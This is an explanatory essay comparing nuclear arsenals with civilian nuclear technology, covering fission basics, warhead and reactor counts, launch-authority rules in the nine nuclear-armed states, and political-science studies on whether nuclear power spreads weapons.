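# Nuclear arsenals as a risk held by few states, and what this implies for frontier AI

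## What does it mean to say that nuclear war risk is separate from civilian nuclear technology?

Nuclear weapons get their energy from reactions inside atomic nuclei, mainly the splitting of uranium or plutonium. Nine states have them: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not publicly acknowledge its arsenal. Nuclear reactions also run power stations and produce the radioactive isotopes that hospitals use to look for tumours. Several times as many countries use nuclear technology for these civilian purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, promotes civilian uses and carries out inspections to check that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons.

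The common claim that the danger of nuclear war has little to do with civilian nuclear technology contains a good deal of truth, but it combines a claim about what existing arsenals can do with a claim about where new ones come from. Telling the two apart requires a little physics.

### Fission, fuel and bombs

When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus usually splits into two lighter ones, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. This is fission, and each new neutron may cause another. Physicists use *k* for the average number of neutrons from each fission that do so. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies away. If it is exactly 1, the reaction continues at a steady rate. Engineers call this state "critical", and it is the normal condition of a working reactor. Bangladesh's first power reactor reached it on 11 October 2026, as NDTV reported in *Bangladesh Flips Nuclear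 Switch, Gets Power From Russia-Made Atomic Plant*.

In a bomb *k* is close to 2, and each generation of fissions lasts around ten billionths of a second, so eighty doublings take less than a microsecond. The last generation has about 2⁸⁰, or 10²⁴, fissions. Across all the generations, roughly a kilogram of uranium splits, releasing as much energy as some 17,000 tonnes of TNT, a little more than the Hiroshima bomb released.

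Very few materials can sustain the explosive chain reaction in a nuclear weapon. The main ones are highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, known together as fissile material, and there are two industrial ways to produce them.

Enrichment starts from natural uranium, which is only 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting. Centrifuges separate the two by their slight difference in weight. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235. Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20 per cent, and bomb designers prefer about 90. About three-quarters of the separative work (the industry's measure of effort) needed to reach 90 per cent is done by the time the uranium reaches 4 per cent. Of every 140 atoms of natural uranium, one is uranium-235. A plant has to remove about 115 of the other atoms to reach 4 per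 cent, then only about 24 more to reach 90 per cent.

Reprocessing used reactor fuel is the way to obtain plutonium. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, so every power station that burns uranium also makes plutonium. It makes up about one per cent of the used fuel and is mixed with waste too radioactive to handle without shielding. To separate it, a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel in acid and extracts the plutonium chemically. Few plants can do this, although used fuel is plentiful. The IAEA's *Nuclear Technology Review 2025* (2025) puts the world's used fuel in storage at more than 300,000 tonnes, with about 7,000 tonnes added each year.

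A power reactor cannot explode like a bomb, partly because of its fuel and partly because its chain reaction is too slow. At 3 to 5 per cent enrichment, the fuel contains too much uranium-238 for fast neutrons, the kind that drive a bomb, to sustain a chain reaction. A power reactor has to slow its neutrons, usually with water, because slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily. This makes each generation of neutrons last thousands of times longer than in a bomb, so if the reaction runs away, the core heats up, swells and breaks apart long before more than a tiny fraction of the fuel has split. In most designs the water also boils off, which stops the chain reaction. The Chernobyl reactor lacked that last protection because it slowed its neutrons with graphite. In 1986 a power surge there caused a steam explosion that blew the reactor open and spread contamination across much of Europe,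 but the explosion was far smaller than a nuclear detonation.

Research reactors are less clearly separate from weapons, because many of them originally ran on highly enriched uranium. They cannot detonate either, but that fuel, when fresh, is potential bomb material. According to *Nuclear Medicine* (Cullen, 2026), a report on a London roundtable about isotope supply, Nigeria converted its only research reactor to low-enriched fuel in 2018.

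### Warheads and reactors, counted

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes the most widely used public figures on nuclear arsenals. In its yearbook chapter *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles and available for use. Most of the others were retired weapons awaiting dismantlement in Russia and the United States. About 4,012 warheads were deployed with missiles and aircraft, including 2,100 to 2,200 on high-alert ballistic missiles, which crews could fire within minutes of an order.

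Nine states have nuclear weapons, but Russia and the United States hold almost 86 per cent of all warheads and around 83 per cent of the usable ones. They also hold nearly all the warheads on high alert, though Britain and France have a few. China has the third-largest arsenal, with about 620 warheads. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that North Korea has perhaps 60, and enough fissile material for at least 30 more.

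These are outsiders' estimates, based on visible missiles, bases and submarines and on the amount of fissile material each state has probably produced. Until recently, outsiders had firmer information about the two largest arsenals from New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic (long-range) warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules, and provided for on-site inspections and regular exchanges of data. Much of it had stopped working before it expired in February 2026 without a successor. Inspections ceased in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, although it promised to respect the limits. The expiry removed the legal ceiling and ended the declarations that, as Kristensen and Korda point out, had given the public official figures on deployments. SIPRI now expects both countries to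 deploy more warheads, Russia by putting more on each missile, and the United States by loading existing launchers more fully, bringing empty ones back into service and adding shorter-range weapons.

More countries run nuclear power reactors than hold nuclear weapons. The IAEA's *In Operation & Suspended Operation* (2026) lists 415 power reactors running in 31 countries in January 2026. The news article *Rooppur nuclear plant feeds national grid for first time* (2026) reports that a Russian-backed plant in Bangladesh began trial supply on 17 November 2026, which would bring the number of countries to 32.

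Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states appear in the IAEA's January list of power reactors, and they run 281 of the 415 reactors, about two-thirds. The other 24 countries on the list have no nuclear weapons. Three of them, South Korea with 26 reactors, Canada with 17 and Japan with 14, have more than nuclear-armed Britain, which has nine. Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons but no power reactors. A nuclear power industry is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an arsenal.

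Research reactors, which are mostly small and used for training, experiments and isotope production, have spread further. At the end of 2024 the IAEA counted 234 operational research reactors in 54 countries, including a few in temporary shutdown. Its full database, which also includes planned and closed reactors, lists 847 in 72 countries (Christensen 2025, *Research Reactor Safety*). Many of these countries never built their own fuel industry. Russia and the United States have taken back used fuel from reactors they supplied, under programmes that began in 1999 and 1996 respectively (Visualizing Energy, *Where are the world’s nuclear research reactors?*).

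The countries that offer nuclear medicine are harder to count. The IAEA's IMAGINE database covers more than 170 countries and territories, but some of them have no such service. The figures for Africa give a better idea of how widely nuclear medicine is available. Cullen reports that 30 of the 50 African states in the IAEA offer some, but only three (South Africa, Egypt and Algeria) make isotopes in their own research reactors.

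The gap between 30 and three comes from how the most common medical isotope is supplied. Technetium-99m, used in about 80 per cent of nuclear medicine procedures, loses half its radioactivity every six hours, too quickly to ship around the world. Suppliers therefore send its parent, molybdenum-99, which has a half-life of nearly 66 hours, in a container called a generator. Hospital staff draw off the technetium as it forms, for up to two weeks. Ghana imports one generator a month. Six reactors produce all the world's molybdenum-99. A hospital can therefore regularly use nuclear technology even if its country has no reactor or enrichment plant and no prospect of getting either.

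### Two claims about independence

The common statement that nuclear war risk is "separate" from civilian nuclear technology may mean that the harm arsenals can do does not grow with the number of countries that use the civilian technology. It may also mean that the spread of civilian technology does not lead more countries to acquire nuclear weapons. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other.

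A rough formula helps to keep them apart. Let the risk in a given year be

R = Σ pᵢ dᵢ

where the sum runs over the holders, pᵢ is the chance that holder *i* uses its weapons that year, and dᵢ is the damage if it does. (This is crude. One state's launch would very likely provoke another's, so the terms are not really independent.) The number of civilian users appears nowhere in it, and that is all the damage claim amounts to. The acquisition claim is about the length of the list over which one sums.

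The damage claim is well supported. The IAEA counts 37 countries that are preparing for or building their first nuclear power stations. If all of them switched on a reactor tomorrow, there would still be between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads on high alert. The anti-nuclear network WISE (2026) records that Italy, Kazakhstan, Lithuania, Germany and Taiwan have all given up nuclear power, but those closures took no warheads out of service. The world's total fell steeply from around 70,000 in the mid-1980s because Washington and Moscow dismantled weapons. President Macron's order to increase the French arsenal in March 2026 was also one government's decision about its own forces.

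Civilian nuclear technology can still affect nuclear war in two ways. First, reactors and stores of used fuel are possible targets. A warhead that hit one would leave worse contamination than the same warhead elsewhere, so more sites could mean somewhat more damage in a war that was already catastrophic. Second, a state with nuclear weapons can use its own civilian plants to support its arsenal. Since 2003 the United States has produced tritium, a gas that boosts the yield of its warheads, in a commercial power reactor at Watts Bar in Tennessee. But this second link depends on the choices of a state that already has the bomb, and it would be the same if no other country had a reactor.

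The acquisition claim is much weaker, because the two industrial routes to fissile material are also steps in making and recycling reactor fuel. The standard example is India's CIRUS reactor, which started in 1960. It made India a supplier of medical isotopes, and a speaker at Cullen's roundtable called it a "game changer" for the country's nuclear medicine, but it also produced the plutonium for India's first nuclear test, in 1974. Political scientists dispute how often civilian programmes have tipped a state towards the bomb. But the people who design and buy reactors act as if there is some connection. Nigeria wants its next research reactor to be "proliferation-resistant" by design, meaning hard to use for weapons, and two British professors have proposed an isotope reactor for export on the same principle.

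New reactor fuels could strengthen the connection between civilian nuclear technology and weapons. The IAEA notes that many of the fuels under development need enrichment above 5 per cent, in some cases up to just under 20. Natural uranium contains about one uranium-235 atom in every 140. Enriching it to 20 per cent removes 135 of the other atoms, and reaching weapons grade requires removing only about four more.

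So the damage claim can be true while the acquisition claim is false. Suppose a country builds an enrichment plant to fuel its power stations, then uses it to make ten warheads. Civilian technology has helped raise the risk of nuclear war, but the increase comes entirely from the warheads and the government that controls them. The dozens of countries that buy their fuel abroad or import a generator for a hospital have added nothing to the risk, and would add nothing if there were twice as many of them. The difference matters for policy because closing reactors would not reduce the danger from existing warheads, while controls on enrichment and reprocessing may well affect how many states hold nuclear weapons in thirty years.

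The history supports the same conclusion as the formula. Nuclear research concentrated on bombs in the 1940s and turned to electricity only in the 1950s, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the World Today*. By 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union had about 20,000 warheads between them, more than the whole world has now. The only countries then supplying a grid with electricity from reactors were the four that had tested a bomb, which were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. The capacity for catastrophe therefore existed before any country without nuclear weapons had nuclear power. Whether other technologies can also become catastrophic before they spread matters well beyond nuclear policy, partly because some researchers expect artificial intelligence to spread slowly and its dangers to build up at the same pace.

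## Who can order a nuclear launch?

The chance that a state uses its nuclear weapons depends partly on who has launch authority, the legal power to order their use. In most of the nine nuclear-armed states, one person holds that authority alone or almost alone. Missile crews, submarine officers and pilots, who are much further down the chain of command, have the physical ability to fire the weapons.

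*The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) compares the rules in all nine nuclear-armed states. The table below is based on its findings, with later changes added for Pakistan and North Korea. For Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel and India, it describes arrangements as of early 2019, and governments may have changed some of them since without disclosing it.

| Holder | Who has launch authority | Must anyone else agree? | If that person dies or cannot act |
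|---|---|---|---|
| United States | President | No | Vice president, then the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and the cabinet in a fixed order |
| Russia | President | Unclear. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff help prepare the order, and their codes may be necessary | Prime minister; after that, unknown |
| United Kingdom | Prime minister | No, though two officials authenticate the order | Up to three deputies, whom the prime minister appoints in secret |
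| France | President | No, though a general on the president's staff reportedly enters a code of his own | President of the Senate; the emergency nuclear succession is secret |
| China | Central Military Commission, under Xi Jinping | Unclear; Xi probably decides alone | Unknown |
| Israel | Prime minister, though no official text exists | Probably the defence minister | An acting prime minister; any special nuclear arrangement is unknown |
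| India | Political Council of the Nuclear Command Authority, with the final decision left to the prime minister | The council deliberates, and the national security adviser may have to authenticate the order | An alternate command authority; its membership is unknown |
| Pakistan | National Command Authority, under the prime minister | Yes in 2019, by consensus or majority vote; unclear since November 2025 | In 2019, the foreign minister and then other civilians; unclear since |
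| North Korea | Kim Jong Un | No | The nuclear forces command, if Kim has delegated the power; succession otherwise unknown |

Some of the collective arrangements constrain leaders less than they appear to. India's 2017 military doctrine gives the prime minister alone the final decision, although only the Political Council can formally authorise use. In Israel, the second person involved in the decision is probably the defence minister, but prime ministers have often held both posts, and nobody outside the system knows what happens then. Xi was the only civilian on China's seven-member commission in 2019, and he has since purged several generals who have sat on it.

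### Pakistan and North Korea since 2019

In 2019, Pakistan's rules for ordering a nuclear launch were the most collective of any nuclear-armed state. Its National Command Authority was made up of five senior politicians and four military chiefs. Lewis and Tertrais thought the military would decide in practice because it had a majority on the committee in charge of nuclear use, but by their own count that committee had five civilians and five officers.

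The 27th Amendment to Pakistan's constitution, passed in November 2025, gave the army more power. The army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, also became chief of defence forces, ranking above the heads of the navy and air force. According to Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025), he has full command of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages the nuclear stockpile. RANE's *Pakistan's New Constitutional Amendment Reforms the Military and Judiciary* (2025) describes a new commander of the National Strategic Command, who is responsible for the nuclear forces and must come from the army. The prime minister appoints the commander, but on the army chief's recommendation, according to *The Reign of One*, an article in the Indian magazine Open.

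The Wire's *How the 27th Amendment Shifts Pakistan Army's Military Control Over Nuclear Weapons* says Munir himself heads the new command. That is probably a mistake, since *Pakistan Army*, a report from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), also describes the commander as a separate officer who reports through the army's chain of command. The amendment also abolished the post of chair of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, which held one of the four military seats on the National Command Authority. The army chief clearly has more control over the weapons now, but it is unclear whether the Authority must still vote before anyone uses them.

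A 2013 North Korean law reserved the final launch order for the supreme commander. *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport, 2022) explains that a new law in September 2022 kept the main lines of strategy but gave more detail on command and control. It gives Kim "monolithic command" of the nuclear forces. If a hostile attack endangers the command system, a strike must follow "automatically and immediately", according to the state news agency's wording in Lincoln Daily News' *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law*.

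North Korea's parliament also amended the constitution in March 2026, and the government published the text in November, according to *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026). Under Article 89, Kim commands the nuclear forces and may delegate their use to a nuclear forces command, whose members he appoints. *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* (Bulin) describes the article, but its headline is misleading because the provision for an automatic strike is in the 2022 law. There is no public evidence of a machine that would fire if Kim died, and "automatically" may mean only that officers have standing orders. Either way, the likely aim is to convince an enemy that killing Kim would not prevent retaliation.

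### Always and never

Every nuclear state wants its weapons to fire whenever its leader orders it and never otherwise. Steps towards one of these goals tend to undermine the other, which the political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never dilemma. If generals can fire without waiting for the capital, an enemy cannot prevent retaliation by killing the leader, but any of those generals could start a war. Requiring a code from the capital for every weapon removes that risk, but an enemy may then be able to prevent retaliation by cutting communications.

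The most common safeguard is the two-person rule, which protects against a launch by a rogue officer but does not stop a leader from ordering one recklessly. The rule takes several forms. Two officers may have to turn keys or enter parts of a code together. In France, a separate chain, usually a special unit of the gendarmerie, verifies any order to use the weapons. In China, according to the analyst Gregory Kulacki, missiles and warheads are under different commands and require separate orders. All nine nuclear-armed states except North Korea claim to have some form of the rule.

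A permissive action link is a lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents it from arming without the right code. The United States, Russia, France and Pakistan are known to use such controls. Britain's defence ministry has argued that its submarines do not need them because so many crew members must act together to fire. American submarines also had no external coded lock until 1997. Before then, a crew that had lost contact with its commanders could technically have fired.

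Coded locks separate the ability to launch nuclear weapons from the authority to order it. The American president has the authority to order a launch but no means of carrying one out. The "nuclear codes" on the president's card only prove the president's identity. The codes that unlock the weapons are held elsewhere, and the crews who handle the weapons cannot fire without them.

### From warning to launch in the United States

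*All the King's Weapons*, a September 2025 Federation of American Scientists report by Knight-Boyle, describes how the United States would go from the first warning of an attack to firing its own missiles. If an enemy launched ballistic missiles at the country, satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines almost instantly and pass the data to command centres in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon. Officers there would make a first estimate of whether the attack was real, then bring increasingly senior people into an emergency conference. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably call the president at once, a few minutes after the launch.

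Ground radars may detect the missiles roughly ten minutes after launch. Radar works on a different physical principle from the satellites' heat sensors, so the same fault is unlikely to produce false readings in both. But the president may have to choose before the radar data arrive. A missile takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States, and experts estimate that detection, notification and sending an order would leave the president less than ten minutes to decide.

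The head of Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, would probably brief the president on the options. A military aide who follows the president everywhere carries these options in a briefcase called the "football". The president can pick a prepared strike, ask planners for a small new one, or wait. To give an order, the president proves his identity to the command centre by reading out a code from a card called the "biscuit". Advisers may object, but none can veto the order.

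The command centre can send the order out within a minute. The message is about 150 characters long and includes the strike plan, the launch time, codes that prove it is genuine and codes that unlock the weapons. Crews receive it in seconds and check it against codes in their safes. Land-based missiles could leave their silos as little as two minutes after the order arrives, and submarine missiles could launch about 15 minutes after. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and the votes of two crews are enough to launch, even if the other three refuse. Nobody can recall or disarm the missiles in flight.

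This haste is mostly meant to allow launch on warning, the option of firing land-based missiles before an incoming attack can destroy them. Their silos are in fixed, known locations, whereas submarines at sea are hard to find. William Perry, a former defence secretary, and the arms-control analyst Tom Collina want to give up this option and take the land-based missiles off alert, because a president cannot undo a launch ordered on a false alarm. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, objects that the missiles' guidance systems were built to run continuously and often fail when crews restart them. He also fears that in a crisis each side would race to put its missiles back on alert, and that whichever side finished first might be tempted to strike.

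Weaver's objections concern taking missiles off alert. A president could leave them on alert and still resolve to wait until the first warheads had landed. The attack would probably destroy many land-based missiles, but Weaver points out that this loss matters much less in a crisis, when more submarines are at sea and bombers are ready to fly. Launch on warning is therefore most useful against a massive surprise attack outside a crisis. Lewis and Tertrais consider a fully disarming surprise attack extraordinarily unlikely for most countries, and think it legitimate to relax procedures designed for one.

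### When nobody can reach the leader

Pre-delegation means that a leader authorises commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances. President Eisenhower began it in 1956 by allowing air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against enemy bombers over American territory. In 1959 he extended it to let certain commanders respond to a major attack if there was no time or no way to contact him. Warning systems and reliable communications with the forces barely existed then.

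Standing orders codenamed Furtherance called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned President Kennedy in 1961 that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian military action might start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the White House. President Johnson cut back the Furtherance orders in 1968. The last known American pre-delegation let the commander of North American air defence use low-yield weapons over the United States and Canada under strict conditions. It ended in 1992, by which time better warning and communications had removed much of the reason for it.

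Each new British prime minister writes to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the government. Past options have included retaliating, not retaliating, using their own judgement and placing themselves under allied command. Pakistan's National Command Authority Act of 2010 also permits delegation to military officers, though the extent of any delegation is unknown.

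Russia has a last-resort launch system called Perimetr. The Kremlin or the General Staff must first switch it on. The officers on duty can then send the launch order only if nuclear detonations on Russian territory are confirmed and all contact with the political and military leadership is lost. Rockets broadcast the order to the surviving forces. Perimetr is often confused with the "Dead Hand", a fully automatic version that Soviet planners considered in the 1980s but never built. Perimetr may reduce the pressure to launch early, since a leader who is sure of retaliation after his own death has less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. But it also leaves the last decision to a few officers who know very little about what has happened.

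Researchers at SIPRI assume that artificial intelligence in nuclear command systems has so far served mainly support functions.

### One decision-maker or two

American presidents did not always control the bomb so closely. In July 1945 the secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved the directive to bomb Japanese cities, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, later described President Truman's role as "one of noninterference". Truman tightened his control the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, when the army chief of staff wrote that no third bomb was to be dropped on Japan without the president's express authority. In 1948 Truman explained that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to use the bomb. Sole authority began as a restraint on the armed forces, and speed became the main argument for it later, during the Cold War.

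Defenders of the president's sole authority to order a launch still make two arguments. The first is that if a launch needed two signatures, the second person might be dead, out of reach or unwilling to sign, and an enemy might gamble on that. The second is that an appointed defence secretary with a veto could overrule the elected commander-in-chief, which may be unconstitutional.

Critics reply that the decision very rarely has to be made in minutes. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued in *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) that there would be time to involve several people in the vast majority of scenarios. Most reform proposals therefore concentrate on first use, meaning nuclear use before an enemy has used nuclear weapons. A bill that Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced in January 2025 would require Congress to approve a nuclear first strike. A bill from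 Representative Scott Peters would require the defence secretary to certify to Congress that the order was valid and legal. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would also require the attorney general to certify that the order was legal, but would drop both certifications under enemy attack.

Knight-Boyle criticizes all of these. First use is hard to distinguish from a response to an imminent attack, and arguing over the distinction could cause delay or confusion in a crisis. A defence secretary is also a weak check on the president who chose them.

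These are real difficulties, but the case for speed applies mainly when missiles are in the air or about to be launched. It is weak when a president is considering using nuclear weapons first in a regional war that has gone on for weeks. The argument that sole authority protects civilian control is weaker still, because two civilians could keep the decision from the generals as well as one could. Sharing the decision also does not seem to weaken deterrence, since Lewis and Tertrais found little evidence that adversaries take more collective systems, such as India's, less seriously.

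Defenders of the present arrangement also reply that, in practice, the president cannot start a nuclear war on a whim. General Robert Kehler, who once led Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that an unexpected order would prompt officers to ask what was going on and to bring in senior advisers. They would have a legal duty to refuse an unlawful order, but only the few people at the top of the chain would know enough to judge whether an order was lawful. Missile crews underground do not know why an order has come and must presume that it is legal.

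Senior officials have at times doubted these checks. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried by President Nixon's behaviour, told officers to come to him or to the secretary of state if Nixon ordered a launch. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, made a similar request of officers in the last weeks of Donald Trump's first term. Neither man had the legal power to stop a valid order.

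Weaver is not much worried about a president who goes mad on an ordinary day, but he sees far less protection against one who behaves erratically during a war, when the law permits much more. In his example, a strike that killed seven million Russian civilians could count as proportionate if lawyers were satisfied that it would save 170 million Americans.

Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best system available, and that only eliminating nuclear weapons would remove its risks. This seems too pessimistic about reform. Most of her objections concern retaliation or giving a second person a veto over every launch, so many of them would not apply to a rule limited to first use when no attack is under way. Such a rule would still raise the constitutional question, and she is probably right that Congress will not pass one.

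### Weapons in allied countries

Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey host American nuclear bombs, and allied pilots would drop some of them in a war. NATO calls this nuclear sharing, but the allies do not share launch authority. American troops guard the bombs, and coded locks keep them unusable until the American president releases them. This arrangement was a major reason for the locks. In 1960, visiting members of Congress were alarmed to find American bombs on allied aircraft with little more than a sentry to stop them taking off, and in 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the weapons in Europe.

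A host government can refuse to let its aircraft and pilots take part, but it cannot order a strike and has no sure way to prevent the United States from using other weapons on its behalf. In NATO's Athens Guidelines of 1962, the United States and Britain promised to consult their allies before using nuclear weapons, but only "if time permits". Britain obtained a more detailed agreement in 1958, which set out a procedure for deciding jointly on the use of American weapons based on its territory, but that too depended on the circumstances at the time. Presidents since Truman have refused any commitment that would limit their freedom to act.

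Russia made a similar arrangement with Belarus in 2023, when President Putin announced that he would station tactical nuclear weapons there and keep control of them. President Lukashenko of Belarus has sometimes talked as if he had a say in their use.

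## Has civilian nuclear power produced more nuclear-armed states?

Only states that have nuclear weapons can order their use, so it matters whether civilian nuclear technology leads more states to acquire them. Political scientists have studied this using half a century of data on most of the world's countries. Their results seem to conflict, partly because they define a civilian nuclear programme differently. They also have few cases to study, since only 17 countries tried to build the bomb between 1954, when the first power reactor began supplying a grid, and 2009.

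### What the studies measured

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) makes the best-known case for a connection between civilian nuclear help and the spread of nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 agreements that pairs of states signed between 1950 and 2000 to share nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a weapon, especially if they also faced a military threat. This was true even of help that suppliers usually regard as harmless, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor.

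In a 2007 article, Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke scored each country on seven capacities, including uranium deposits, chemical engineers, explosives specialists and electricity production. Countries with higher scores were more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. But a country can have most of these capacities without a reactor, so their result is better evidence about industrial development than about nuclear power.

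In a 2014 study of technical aid from the IAEA, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries that had received help with the fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to dealing with used fuel, were more likely to have weapons programmes. This is awkward for the IAEA, which both gives the aid and inspects how countries use it.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, asked more narrowly whether countries with nuclear energy programmes were more likely to start a serious attempt to get nuclear weapons. He counted a country as having an energy programme only if it had a power reactor in operation or under construction, so research reactors did not count. Signs of a serious attempt included a cabinet-level decision to seek weapons or work on technology with no other use. In his main dataset, which runs from 1954 to 2000 and covers about 130 countries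 in an average year, he found no reliable difference between countries with and without energy programmes.

Fuhrmann and Miller can both be right about their own data because they measure different things. Miller names 24 countries in Fuhrmann's dataset that signed agreements related to nuclear power but did not begin building a power reactor during the period the dataset covers. Five of them (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) tried to get nuclear weapons. Miller classes all five as having sought the bomb without an energy programme, whereas Fuhrmann's measure can count them as recipients of civilian help.

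A government that already wants the bomb has good reason to seek foreign reactors and training, so some of Fuhrmann's correlation may come from governments signing civilian agreements because they wanted weapons. Sweden's early nuclear energy programme, for instance, was partly a plan to make plutonium for bombs. But even when the ambition came first, civilian help may have made it easier to pursue.

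### Fifteen weapons programmes

WISE International argues that Miller's own figures contradict him, because in his data countries with a power reactor operating or under construction are more than twice as likely to start a weapons programme in a given year. WISE is right about the rates, which are 0.51 per cent a year in those countries and 0.20 per cent in the rest.

Miller also reports the opposite result when only operating reactors count, with a yearly chance of 0.17 per cent for countries with a reactor and 0.25 per cent for those without one. Dividing the data into three groups explains the two results, which WISE International calls contradictory and inexplicable. The table does this with counts calculated from Miller's percentages. A country-year is one country observed for one year.

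| Power reactors | Country-years | Weapons programmes started | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| Under construction, none operating | 188 | 3 | 1.6% |
| At least one operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |

All of the extra risk falls in the years when a country was building a power reactor and had none running. Perhaps governments tend to consider electricity and weapons together at that stage, and become more cautious once they depend on a working power station. The pattern could also be chance, since those years include only three weapons programmes.

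This is also why a doubling of the risk can be statistically insignificant. A reactor was operating or under construction in about one-eighth of country-years. If reactors made no difference, about two of the 15 weapons programmes should have started in those years, but four did. Chance alone would produce four or more about one time in nine. Miller's test gives a p-value of 0.10, meaning a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten if there were no real difference. Researchers usually call a result significant only if the p-value is below 0.05, so WISE International is wrong to call this one significant.

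The result depends on a couple of countries. The same test would give a p-value of about 0.02 if five of the 15 programmes were in the reactor group, and about 0.4 if three were. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.8 to 8, so the data are consistent with anything from a slightly lower risk to an eightfold increase.

Rich industrial countries are also more likely to build both reactors and bombs. Miller tried to allow for this with nine statistical models, most of which adjusted for wealth and industry or for political conditions such as rivalries and alliances. In seven of them, energy programmes were associated with a lower chance of seeking weapons, but the effect was not statistically significant in any of the nine. In one model that adjusted for wealth and industry, having a reactor in operation or under construction raised the odds by 40 per cent, while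 having a basic level of industry multiplied them by about seven. Much of the apparent doubling therefore seems to reflect industrial development.

Miller admits that such rare events limit what his tests can detect, so the tests do not show that power reactors have no effect. The individual histories are better evidence against the old fear that a power programme usually leads to a bomb. By Miller's count, 28 countries had energy programmes at some point between 1945 and 2009 and never seriously pursued nuclear weapons. Only five countries (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) started an energy programme before a weapons programme. Of these, only Argentina already had a power reactor running, and scholars disagree about whether it ever wanted a bomb.

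WISE International thinks this count understates nuclear power's role, because interest in reactors can help a weapons programme even if nobody builds one. John Gorton, Australia's prime minister from 1968 to 1971, later said that a power reactor had appealed to him partly because it could also make an atomic bomb. Khidhir Hamza, a scientist in Iraq's weapons programme, described a 1973 decision to buy a research reactor and fuel plants under cover of preparing for nuclear power. WISE International would therefore move Australia and Iraq into the group with energy programmes.

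The histories are relevant, but moving only those two countries would bias the comparison. If an interest in nuclear power counts as a programme, the group should also include Denmark, New Zealand, Uruguay and many others that signed agreements and never sought a bomb.

Miller found little sign that energy programmes helped countries that sought the bomb to get it. Four of the nine with energy programmes succeeded (France, India, Pakistan and South Africa), as did three of the eight without them (China, Israel and North Korea). North Korea is hard to classify, because a foreign consortium briefly worked on building a power reactor there before the country's first nuclear test. If North Korea is counted as having had an energy programme, the success rates become 50 per cent with a programme and about 29 per cent without, but chance could easily explain even that gap.

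### Why an energy programme might hold a state back

Miller accepts that energy programmes make a bomb technically easier to build, since they train nuclear engineers and can produce plutonium. He argues that they also led governments that feared the spread of weapons to create political obstacles, which roughly cancelled out the technical help.

An energy programme attracts attention because the country buys equipment from foreign firms, its reactors are visible to satellites, and inspectors usually visit. To test the effect, Miller examined 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were seeking nuclear weapons. Where there was an energy programme, analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 15 per cent of assessments, overestimated it in 48 per cent and were right in 37 per cent. Where there was none, the figures were 52, 15 and 33 per cent. Energy programmes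 seem to have made analysts more suspicious but not much better informed.

Suspicion can still slow a weapons programme. The United States imposed sanctions in 29 per cent of the years in which a country with a nuclear energy programme was seeking weapons, compared with 9 per cent of such years for countries without one.

Iraq benefited from having no nuclear power programme. In 1983 the Central Intelligence Agency could identify no Iraqi weapons programme, and judged that Iraq could reach a weapons capability by the 1990s only if it soon obtained a large foreign reactor. Iraq secretly developed enrichment instead. It was probably a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War and its aftermath ended the work.

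Energy programmes also make a state more vulnerable to sanctions, because few countries can supply everything their reactors need. When Miller was writing, 31 countries had nuclear power but only 12 made fuel rods for light water reactors, the most common type. In the 1970s, Taiwan was seeking both nuclear power and nuclear weapons. At a meeting in 1977, most of the officials present said Taiwan had to accept American demands, because it would soon get half its electricity from nuclear plants and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced similar pressure, and Canada threatened to withhold reactors if Seoul built a reprocessing plant. Both governments gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s, though American threats over military protection and aid were also a major reason.

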